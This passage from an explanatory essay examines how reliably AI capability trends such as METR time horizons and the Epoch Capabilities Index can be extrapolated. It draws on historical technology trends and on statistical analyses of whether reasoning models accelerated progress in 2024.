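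where u is unemployment, u* is its normal level, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expect. Suppose inflation has varied around 2% for years and everyone expects 2%. The data will show half a point less unemployment for every extra point of inflation. A government that trusts this pattern might raise inflation to 6% and expect unemployment to fall by two points. Once people expect 6%, the bracket is zero and unemployment returns to normal. The 0.5 never changed, but the pattern in the data disappeared.

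The old relation between training compute and capability also failed. It depended on how developers split their compute between pretraining and post-training, and they changed the split once reasoning training proved effective.

Lucas accepted that the economic models he criticised could be good at short-term forecasting, but he objected to using them to predict the effects of a new policy. An AI trend line has the same limitation. It may be a reasonable guide to next year's time horizon if companies carry on as before, but a government cannot use it to predict the effects of a cap on training compute, because developers would respond to the cap.

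### Forecasts with neither precedent nor theory

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar test to probabilities. They argue that a probability is only a guess unless the forecaster can justify it by induction from a reference class of similar past events or by deduction from a trusted theory.

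On this view, the reliability of a forecast depends on how closely the future event resembles past ones. A coin toss is at the reliable end. Estimates of car-accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer uses for comparison, which is good enough for setting premiums. Political events are harder to forecast because it is less clear which past events to compare them with. A Greek exit from the euro, for example, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Human extinction caused by AI is harder still, because nothing in the past resembles it closely enough.

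Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of impacts larger than any on record. Narayanan and Kapoor accept extrapolating this far outside the data because the system is purely physical, and they see no comparable model for AI.

Their objections concern the probability of extinction, and they don't all apply equally to benchmark trends. The lack of a theory is almost as much of a problem for trends, but the lack of a reference class is less serious, because forecasters have past measurements of AI capability and can compare it with other technologies. They still have to choose which part of the record to use. METR's doubling time is 196 days over the whole record and 109 days from 2024 on, and the two soon lead to very different forecasts.

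| Years ahead | Growth at 196 days | Growth at 109 days | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6-fold | 10-fold | 2.8 |
| 2 | 13-fold | 100-fold | 8 |
| 5 | 640-fold | 110,000-fold | 170 |

A planner could probably tolerate the disagreement after one year, but after five years the choice of starting date affects the forecast more than anything else does.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about track records hardly applies to forecasts of METR's time horizon, because anyone can check a forecast for next year within a year, provided METR can still measure it. The objection is much stronger against extinction forecasts, which depend on very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts for the better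 forecaster to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead. In a 2022 tournament, the upper-quartile estimate of extinction risk by 2100 among AI experts was 12%, at least a hundred times the lower-quartile estimate among specialist forecasters.

A product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, replied that probabilities are useful even for unique events, because people make claims about such events anyway and words like "negligible" mean different things to different readers. Forecasts also show how opinion changes with the evidence. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukrainian territory at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February, though some newspaper commentators had still been predicting that it would not.

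The Ukraine case shows that a crowd can learn something useful about an event with no obvious reference class. But it is only one case, and the reply's author chose it after the outcome was known. The forecasters could also see troop movements and had a deadline about a year away. The reply is therefore more convincing about AI progress over months than about extinction over decades. It suggests that people who repeatedly do well on short-term AI questions may understand the causes better than others, and observers can test this without an agreed theory.

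### Knowing the height of the line without knowing what it means

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction from advanced AI, accepts that a line that has been straight for years will often continue for another year or two. But it objects that nobody knows which height on the line matters, in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

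MIRI's example is perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 5% has a perplexity of 20, which falls to 10 if the probability rises to 10%. A forecaster might predict that fall accurately without knowing how well the new model would play chess. Developers have to run the model to find out, and MIRI thinks the same is true of dangerous abilities.

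This objection applies less to METR's time horizon because it is measured in time, which has meaning outside the test; eight hours, for example, is a working day. But even a correct forecast that models will complete month-long software tasks half the time would not establish whether they could run a research laboratory, since much of that work is less well defined than METR's tasks. The objection is therefore strongest when someone uses a benchmark forecast to date AGI or catastrophe.

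In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) worries about tasks that the trend line leaves out. People who extrapolate from current systems tend to imagine the same systems doing the same things better. Erdil points to a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table omitted question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, the abilities people cared about most in 2025.

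Erdil finds the same mistake in an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7% over ten years. He reconstructs it roughly as follows. Language models could affect 20% of tasks, and automation would be worth the cost for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Cutting costs by 15% on these tasks makes them about 17.6% more productive, so total productivity rises by about 0.8%. Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that is merely a better language model. But the same arithmetic would give 2.4% if AI could eventually affect 60% of tasks, and the current 20% is no evidence against that possibility.

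Erdil's examples are all forecasts that turned out, or may turn out, too low, so they do not show how often extrapolation overestimates progress. He also concedes that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. That concession covers most uses of METR's chart, but not tasks on which every current model scores near zero, because those have no trend to extend.

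For those tasks he would start from the human brain. By his estimates, 10²⁴ operations should be enough to train a system that matches a person at a cognitive task, given the right algorithm, and developers have already passed that level. What they lack is the algorithm. Evolution found one with a search that cannot have taken more than about 10⁴⁵ operations, while AI developers had spent somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. Erdil treats every power of ten between the present total and 10⁴⁵ as equally likely to be where they succeed. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of success by then is

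3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers have options that evolution lacked.

Erdil's calculation replaces a trend with something more like a theory, but its result depends heavily on the upper limit. If success were certain to come by 10³⁵ operations, the same formula would give 60%. Narayanan and Kapoor regard estimates based on the brain as far more tenuous than asteroid models, and the calculation does not overcome that objection. But it does show that a forecaster can reject extrapolation and still estimate a substantial chance of rapid progress.

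### An unforeseen method can also speed progress up

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, consider it close to impossible to predict true paradigm shifts or their effects. They define such shifts narrowly, as completely new network designs or training procedures, such as networks that communicate in brief spikes as neurons do. They treat longer memory, learning after deployment and extra inference-time compute as evolutions of the current paradigm, which large research communities are already working on. Reasoning models changed the main way developers improved their systems in 2024, but they would therefore count as an evolution and not as the kind of shift that Genewein and colleagues consider nearly impossible to predict.

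Genewein and colleagues still extrapolate, but mainly the inputs to AI progress. They estimate that each year hardware improves 1.5-fold, investment in it grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these multiply effective compute about 11-fold a year, which they round down to tenfold, or ten billion-fold over a decade. If the true rate were fivefold, the total after ten years would be about a thousand times smaller. They stress that such uncertainties grow rapidly, and they leave open whether capability would rise in proportion to effective compute or much more slowly.

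People who hold this view also say that new paradigms shouldn't be dismissed just because they are hard to predict. A new method might use far less data or energy, or remove a basic limit of current networks. Developers are most likely to look for one when the current method reaches its ceiling, so reaching that ceiling could lead to either a long plateau or a burst of progress.

Doubt about a trend should therefore widen a forecast in both directions. Suppose time horizons have been doubling every six months, which would make them 16 times longer after two years. Now suppose an unforeseen change is equally likely to shorten the doubling time to three months or lengthen it to 12. The horizon would then grow either 256-fold or fourfold, an average of 130-fold, which is well above the original forecast. Distrusting the six-month trend removes the reason to expect 16-fold growth without providing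 a reason to expect less.

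## What happened to trends in other technologies when the method changed

Other technologies have been through many more changes of method than AI has. Some of their trends continued at much the same rate, some became steeper and some stopped. It is harder to say how often each happens, because people mostly collect striking cases.

### Computing from relays to microprocessors

Computing is the usual example of a trend that continued through changes of method. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006. He measured speed relative to a person who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. Between 1850 and 2006, the inflation-adjusted cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion.

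The cost fell very unevenly. Nordhaus fitted a line whose slope could change in 1945 and every ten years after that. The table gives each slope as the time the cost took to halve.

| Period | Main types of machine | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Mechanical, electromechanical, relays | Over a century, if it fell at all |
| 1945 to 1955 | Valves (vacuum tubes) | 1.5 years |
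| 1955 to 1965 | Valves, then transistors | 1.6 years |
| 1965 to 1975 | Transistors, first microprocessors | 1.9 years |
| 1975 to 1985 | Transistors, then microprocessors | 3.2 years |
| 1985 to 1995 | Microprocessors | 0.9 years |
| 1995 to 2006 | Microprocessors | 1.1 years |

A statistical test puts the great break at 1944, although neighbouring years fit almost as well. A forecaster in 1945 who extended the earlier slope for ten years would have predicted a 6% fall in cost, but on the fitted line the cost fell about 90-fold.

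The later changes of method fit the usual story better. The slope hardly changed when transistors replaced valves in the late 1950s. But the slowest decade came just after the first microprocessors, and the next clear acceleration came around 1985, when microprocessors were already well established. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s. An analyst could not have used the dates of new methods in this record to predict when the slope would change.

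Part of the 1944 break might come from a change in measurement, because Nordhaus rated early machines by how fast they added and later ones on broader tasks. He checked this by directly testing addition and multiplication on a modern computer. The computer was 470 billion times faster than a person on this test, compared with 410 billion times faster on his index. The figures before 1945 are rough, and estimates for the same machine differ by as much as a factor of three, but errors of that size cannot account for a 90-fold fall in a decade.

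### Trends that became steeper

Around 2008, laboratories began to replace the older DNA sequencing technique with machines that read millions of DNA fragments in parallel. The cost of sequencing a human genome then fell much faster for several years before the decline slowed again. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, analysed 13 yearly costs from the US National Human Genome Research Institute. The cost fell by an average of 57% a year, but so unevenly that an ordinary year could bring anything from almost no change to a fivefold fall.

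Some other technologies also improved much faster after a new method arrived. The rates below come from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated 2020), a collection of historical trends by the research group AI Impacts, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a summary by one of the investigation's authors.

| Measure | New method | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
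| Books produced in Western Europe | Printing press | Doubled in 104 years | Doubled in 43 years |
| Brightest artificial light | Argon flashes in 1943, then lasers | About 0.5% a year | About 90% a year |
| Land speed record | Jet-propelled cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
| Airspeed record | Fairey Delta 2 jet, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Warmest superconductor | Copper-oxide ceramics, 1987 | 0.41 °C a year | 5.7 °C a year |

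Superconductors show why it is risky to forecast a ceiling from theory. These materials carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. Physicists thought a successful 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). Researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature in 1986, and one that did so above 90 kelvin in 1987. By 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin. The physical laws had not changed, but the supposed limit did not apply to the new materials.

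### Trends that stalled

Steeper growth does not always last. The airspeed record rose quickly after 1956 but has not changed since 1976, when it reached about 3,500 km/h (2,200 mph). Fifty more years at 129 mph a year would have taken it to about 8,600 mph. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander attributes the stall to the limits of the last engine type and an unwillingness to pay for a new one.

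A lack of demand can end a trend even when engineers could continue it. The SS *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It never filled its holds, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. Egyptian pyramids reached 146.5 metres within about a century, and Grace notes that people then built nothing taller for nearly four thousand years.

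Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, rose roughly 30% a year in Nordhaus's data, from 182 million for the typical machine in the 1990s to 1.8 billion in 2000 to 2006. Clock speeds then stalled in the mid-2000s at a little under four billion, because faster chips produced more heat than they could shed. At the earlier rate, they would have passed 400 billion by 2023, but desktop chips now reach only about six billion.

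Computing kept getting cheaper after clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip and got more work out of each clock cycle. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, accounted for new types of chip and cloud computing and found that the cost of computation continued to fall rapidly. The decline has slowed since the mid-2010s. A forecaster who treated clock speed as the cause of progress would have declared the trend over about ten years before it slowed.

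### How often did technologies jump ahead of their trends?

The AI Impacts researchers set out to count the times a technology jumped far ahead of its trend. They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, an invention that takes it to 800 today has delivered 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. They counted jumps of at least ten years and classed those of 100 years or more as large.

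AI Impacts found 88 such jumps in 38 trends, 39 of them large. Many came from records too noisy or sparse to predict the next point. After setting those aside, the researchers were left with ten events that had clearly produced a large jump in at least one trend. These include the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919 and the first intercontinental missile in 1957. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large and clear jump.

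Grace also counted changes in slope, which matter more than jumps for extrapolation. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15, such a change coincided with a jump. If that pattern is real, a sudden advance is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old trend. Grace calls this a quick observation that someone should check.

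These shares can't be read as the chance that an ordinary trend will break, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. According to AI Impacts (2019), they gathered around ninety suggestions, many of them from a Facebook question, a Quora question and personal contacts, and people asked for examples of sudden progress will rarely suggest gradual progress. AI Impacts therefore treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound. The study also counts only jumps forward. It doesn't count a record that stands for four thousand years as a discontinuity, so it gives no estimate of how often trends stall.

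Even in this selected group, several trends continued without a jump when the method changed. The capacity of communication lines, measured as information carried multiplied by distance, had no jump of ten years' progress or more between 1840 and 2015, a period that runs from the telegraph to optical fibre. The strength of the best chess programs had no jump of that size between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend in its image-recognition contest, though the researchers had just two years of earlier results to compare it with.

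Some of the jumps were less sudden than they looked. Aeroplanes had improved steadily since 1903, but they could not compete for the fastest Atlantic crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When one did in 1919, it crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Anyone who had plotted the range and speed of aircraft could have anticipated this jump, but the record for Atlantic crossings contained only ships until then. METR's main trend line has the same limitation. It follows the best model at each date, so a new method that is improving fast but is still behind the leaders would not affect it.

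### Farmer and Lafond's test of extrapolation

Farmer and Lafond asked how wrong a forecaster would have been who extended every trend without knowing anything about the technology. They started from the idea that the cost of a technology changes by about the same percentage each year, plus a random shock:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change and n is the shock, whose standard deviation is K. This is a random walk with drift. A shock permanently shifts the path, so after an unusually good year the forecaster starts from the new, lower cost and does not expect it to return to the old trend.

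The forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it for τ years. The expected squared error is then

E[error²] = K² (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate with time. The second comes from error in the estimated slope, which matters more the further the forecaster extends the line. More years of data shrink the second term but don't change the first. For solar panels, with K = 0.15, the typical error ten years ahead is a factor of 2.3 with five years of data and 1.7 with 33 years. It would still be 1.6 if the forecaster knew the true slope exactly.

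Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies by forecasting costs from each past date, using only the previous six years of data. They made 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be because good and bad years come in runs. When they allowed part of each year's shock to carry over into the next, the predicted errors matched the real ones at nearly every horizon. They had chosen the strength of the carry-over to produce that match, though a single value could easily have failed to fit twenty horizons.

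Their main example is the price of solar panels, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. The table applies their formula, including the carry-over, to their estimates. The range covers two standard deviations either way, or about 95% of outcomes.

| Year | Central forecast ($ per watt) | 95% range | Factor either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.74 | 0.55 to 1.01 | 1.4 |
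| 2018 | 0.50 | 0.19 to 1.28 | 2.6 |
| 2023 | 0.30 | 0.07 to 1.29 | 4.3 |
| 2030 | 0.15 | 0.02 to 1.18 | 7.9 |

By 2030, the top of the forecast range for panel costs is about sixty times the bottom. Planners could still use the forecast, since it gives only about a 5% chance that panels will cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Without a law behind it, extrapolation can offer a central forecast and a range whose width has some support from the record of other technologies.

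Wright's law, a common alternative to extrapolating cost over time, predicts that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up that Lafond co-wrote, compared forecasts based on production with forecasts based on time. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts.

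### Does the test cover changes of method?

The test covers changes of method only indirectly. Farmer and Lafond did not record when producers switched methods, and their model has no term for a lasting change of slope. But they left several clear breaks in the data, so the errors they measured include those caused by the breaks. They conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

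The researchers' forecast errors also shrank as they used longer histories, up to 16 years, the longest they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. This supports the same conclusion, because older data would make forecasts worse if slopes often changed permanently.

But the choice of technologies made the test easier. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster partway through such a record could not have known that the trend would fail and would have extended it. About three-quarters of the remaining technologies are chemicals, and most of the data on these chemicals come from a book published in 1972, just before the 1973 oil shock made many of them more expensive to produce. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead,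 progress also tended to be slower than predicted, though few records are long enough to test this.

In DNA sequencing, one large change of method greatly increased the measured noise. The 13 years of data that include the new machines give a K of 0.83, the highest of all 53 technologies. With that K, the simple formula forecasts a 67-fold fall in cost over five years, with a 95% range from a rise of about a quarter to a 5,500-fold fall. A forecaster in 2007, who had seen only the older sequencing method, would have measured much less noise and given a far narrower range, and the actual cost soon fell well below it. The forecasting method is therefore calibrated on average across many technologies, but it can fail badly for one that is about to change in this way.

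AI forecasters are closer to the sequencing case than to the chemicals. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster also had noisier trends. K rose by about three-quarters of a point for each extra point in the yearly rate of decline, for reasons they could not establish. The records for AI are also short. METR's begins in 2019 and gives about seven yearly changes, so the τ²/m term equals the first term at a horizon of only seven years. The data for all 53 technologies are costs or prices, and nobody has run the same test on a large set of capability measures.

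### Breaks that depend on the measure

The same invention can be a huge jump by one measure and no advance by another, as nuclear weapons show. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight rose from roughly half to twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

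Nuclear weapons brought no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* estimates that an early weapon with the force of 200,000 tonnes of TNT cost about $25 million to make, compared with $21 million for that much TNT. The evidence on costs is weak, and the $25 million leaves out the development programme, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. But no aircraft could have carried 200,000 tonnes of TNT, so anyone worried about the destruction of a city needed to track energy per kilogram, because the smooth trend in cost would have falsely reassured them.

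The first transatlantic telegraph carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, when the fastest ships took more than a week. AI Impacts counts this jump in the speed of a short message as equal to 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. At the telegraph's speed, a text of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship.

The size and number of jumps also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. It was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for the faster-than-exponential growth of the warships AI Impacts used for comparison. Land speed records contain four ten-year jumps if an analyst fits several straight lines to them, but none if the analyst fits a single line to all of them.

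AI forecasters also have to choose which trend to extrapolate. GPT-5 broke the earlier relationship between training compute and capability, but it stayed on the trend of capability by release date. Similarly, computing kept getting cheaper after clock speeds stalled.

Broad measures also tend to be smoother than narrow ones. Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend when the trend tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 per trend otherwise. A leap in one skill may barely move a broad index such as the ECI. The smoothness of the index is some reason to expect the overall score to keep rising through another change of method, but much weaker evidence about any particular ability. A government that wants warning of a jump in hacking ability would have to track that ability separately and decide in advance how far above the trend line a new model must be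 to count as a jump.

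## Whether reasoning models broke the trend in 2024

AI capability has risen about twice as fast since 2024 as it did in the two years before, according to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and most other measures that go back far enough. The first reasoning models appeared in the same year, and forecasts that extended the earlier trend were clearly wrong within six months. Reasoning training is the most likely main cause. But some statistical fits place the change before the first reasoning model, and models without this training also improved quickly in 2024.

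### How Epoch AI tested for an acceleration

The fullest study is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. Epoch fitted several curves to past results and checked which of them best predicted models released later. It used four measures:

- The ECI.
- The logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, which rises in a straight line if the horizon doubles at a steady rate.
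- An index of mathematical ability, which Epoch built from answers to individual questions in several benchmarks.
- A similar index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for machine-learning problems.

Epoch compared eight curves, where y is the score and t is the time in years since the first model in the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant progress |
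| Two separate lines | y = a₁ + b₁t without reasoning, y = a₂ + b₂t with it | A jump, a new slope or both |
| Bent line | A straight line with at most one break | A change of slope at a date the data determine |
| Logarithmic acceleration | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Slowly rising speed |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steadily rising speed |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p > 1 | Rising speed |
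| Exponential | y = a + beᶜᵗ | Speed that grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at the date t₀ |

To test the curves, Epoch fitted each one to data up to a cutoff date and used it to predict every later model. It then moved the cutoff forward by one model and repeated the process.

Epoch decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their root mean square error, roughly the size of a typical miss, on forecasts up to six months ahead. The first cutoff was January 2024 for METR's horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for the maths index and January 2025 for WeirdML V2. Epoch also repeated the analysis with different selections of data, such as only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and reached the same broad conclusions.

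On the ECI, METR's time horizons and the maths index, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration.

This is good evidence that forecasters should have stopped using the old trend line once reasoning models existed, but not that they could have predicted the change, because nobody can fit a trend line to reasoning models before any exist.

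Epoch also left out one model at a time to check whether the ranking of the curves depended on any single model. Several accelerating curves still fit nearly as well as the best one, so Epoch could not establish a precise growth rate. The same problem came up with global warming, where a bent line and a smooth curve both fit the recent data but lead to different temperatures in 2040. For AI, two separate lines imply steady progress at the new rate, while a hyperbola implies progress that keeps accelerating without limit.

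### Mathematics, programming and WeirdML

The three measures that sped up depend heavily on mathematics and programming. AI companies have targeted both subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check most of the answers. Epoch warns that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have seen the same acceleration.

WeirdML V2 also involves programming but shows no acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because the test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions. If so, the 2024 acceleration was partly specific to how developers now train and use models.

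The result for WeirdML V2 is weak, however. Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real change of slope. The first test forecast also started in January 2025, when reasoning models were already on the market.

### The size of the change

In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted two new lines to the ECI, one through 13 record-setting reasoning models and the other through 10 record-setting models without reasoning training. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other at 132.6, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at 6 points a year.

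The slower line ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, because Epoch treats every later model as a reasoning model, so nobody can observe how fast models without reasoning training would have improved since then. The two groups also aren't fully separate. In early 2025 Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, noted that the version of xAI's Grok 3 without reasoning did well on competition mathematics, which suggested that xAI had trained it on the output of reasoning models.

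METR's time horizons also began growing faster, but estimates of the speed-up vary widely. From GPT-2 in 2019 to the November 2023 version of GPT-4, horizons doubled roughly every six months, or fourfold a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that they have doubled every 89 days since 2024 on the enlarged task suite, or about 17-fold a year, compared with about tenfold on the original suite. A bent line that Epoch AI fitted to METR's data implies a speed-up of only 40%. Ho and colleagues get 75% by comparing METR's early estimates of seven months per doubling before the change and four months after it.

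### Why the fitted break comes too early

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to November 2025. The best fit bends on 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, o1-preview. The ECI rises by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 after it. When Epoch resampled the models and fitted the line again, 90% of the bends fell between 17 March 2023 and 19 August 2024, a range that also ends before o1-preview's release.

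Estimates differ on when the trend in METR's time horizons changed. Epoch put the change in October 2024, just after o1-preview. An informal reanalysis estimated the date thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the record-setting models. The median date was in late April, and 90% of the results fell between the start of 2023 and mid-May 2024.

Part of the explanation is that the two halves of a bent line must meet, so the line can't jump. If capability did jump in September 2024, a bent line has to bend earlier to reach the higher level. Epoch's two separate ECI lines illustrate this. The reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the other one in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model was available. Resampling doesn't remove this bias, because the two halves of every refitted line must also meet.

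A misdated model may also have moved the bend. The data behind the April date list Gemini 1.5 Pro as a May 2024 model with 132.3 points, four points above GPT-4o from the same month. The September 2026 edition of the index lists two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one from May with 127.2 points and one from September with 132.7. The earlier data seem to have paired the September score with the May date, which would tend to make the bend appear earlier.

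Despite these two problems, there is still a case for an earlier change, because progress also sped up among models without reasoning training. In February 2024, Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.3 points higher on the ECI than GPT-4, which was almost a year older. GPT-4.5, released a year after Claude 3 Opus, scored 11.1 points higher than Claude 3 Opus. The average of 6 points a year for these models therefore combines a nearly flat year with a fast one. On METR's original tasks, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, had a horizon of 30 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for the reasoning model o1-preview.

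### Rival explanations

Developers may have started using reinforcement learning on checkable problems before they trained models to write out long chains of reasoning. Some observers suspected that this explained why Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at programming for its time. If so, the acceleration would have come from the same family of methods as reasoning models but started a few months earlier. Epoch AI also says its division between reasoning and non-reasoning models is imperfect. Within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, trained models to reason in writing, and let them use more computation per answer.

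Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models to give answers that people prefer, doesn't fit the timing well, because OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022, two years before the change. Better training data might have helped, but outsiders can't tell when the data improved. More training compute accounts for part of the score of GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much as GPT-4, but it doesn't account for o1's score. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* explains that o1 improved greatly on GPT-4o without much more training compute.

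The slow period before the change may also have been unusual. GPT-4 used ten times as much compute as earlier models, and for nearly two years few developers used much more. In Epoch AI's *AI progress is about to speed up*, Ege Erdil gives several reasons for such pauses. Training methods keep improving, so a company gets more from the same compute if it waits. Each tenfold increase in compute also requires new engineering and more chips. A cluster typically costs about ten times as much as the training run, so a $300 million run requires about $3 billion of hardware.

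Epoch's older scores offer some support for this explanation. Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021, scored 104 and GPT-4 scored 125.8, a rise of about 17 points a year. Scores then barely rose for a year before the fast rise began. The average rise from Gopher to September 2026 is about 13 points a year, close to the recent slope, so the change in 2024 may have been a return to an older pace.

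The evidence for that older pace is limited. Epoch had to relax its rules to include models from before 2023, and its 90% interval for Gopher runs from 82 to 110. With these older models included, Epoch still preferred a bent line to a straight one in about 80% of resamples, using a criterion that penalises extra parameters. A change in 2024 is therefore more likely than not, but the slope before reasoning models depends heavily on whether the data start with GPT-4 or with earlier models.

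### Could a forecaster have detected the break quickly?

Ho and colleagues tested how soon their method would detect a sudden acceleration. They generated artificial benchmark scores for models whose rate of improvement doubled at a known date, then fitted a bent line to the estimated capabilities of the leading models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope at least doubled.

With a realistic amount of noise, the method detected the change within two to three months. Noise affected detection time more than any other factor did. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did.

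The method was much worse at staying silent when nothing had happened. In artificial data without any acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose that a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has doubled in speed, and that the method always detects a real doubling. After an alarm, the chance of a real one is

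0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38) = 23%

The alarm more than doubles the forecaster's confidence, but a false alarm is still more likely. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, not as proof. A forecaster who also knew that OpenAI had just introduced a new training method would have had reason to start well above 10%. The same alarm would raise a starting estimate of 50% to 72%.

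On actual data, Ho and colleagues found that the slope increased 1.95-fold from April 2024, just below their threshold of two for detecting an acceleration. Anyone applying that threshold strictly would have missed an acceleration that several later analyses support.

### A forecast from June 2024

In June 2024 the best model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an ECI score of 130. To calculate the error from using the old slope, suppose a forecaster had extended the line from there at 8.3 points a year, Epoch's estimate of the slope before the bend.

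| Date | Best model | Forecast | Measured ECI | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | 134.1 | 142.7 | 8.6 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 139.4 | 150.0 | 10.6 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 142.2 | 155.1 | 12.8 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 146.3 | 162.5 | 16.1 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 148.3 | about 167 | about 19 |

Nearly half of the final error had appeared by December 2024, six months into the forecast. The rest built up over the next 21 months, as capability grew faster than the old trend. A jump followed by faster growth would produce this pattern.

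Models reached about the level forecast for September 2026 more than a year early, in the summer of 2025. OpenAI's o3-pro scored 147.5 that June and GPT-5 scored 150 in August. Uncertainty about the old slope is too small to explain the error. Epoch's 90% interval for it is 6 to 11 points a year, and even 11 would have given only 154 by September 2026.

A forecaster who knew in June 2024 that the new slope would be 14 points a year would still have predicted about 161, which is 6 points too low. The forecaster would also have needed to know about the jump.

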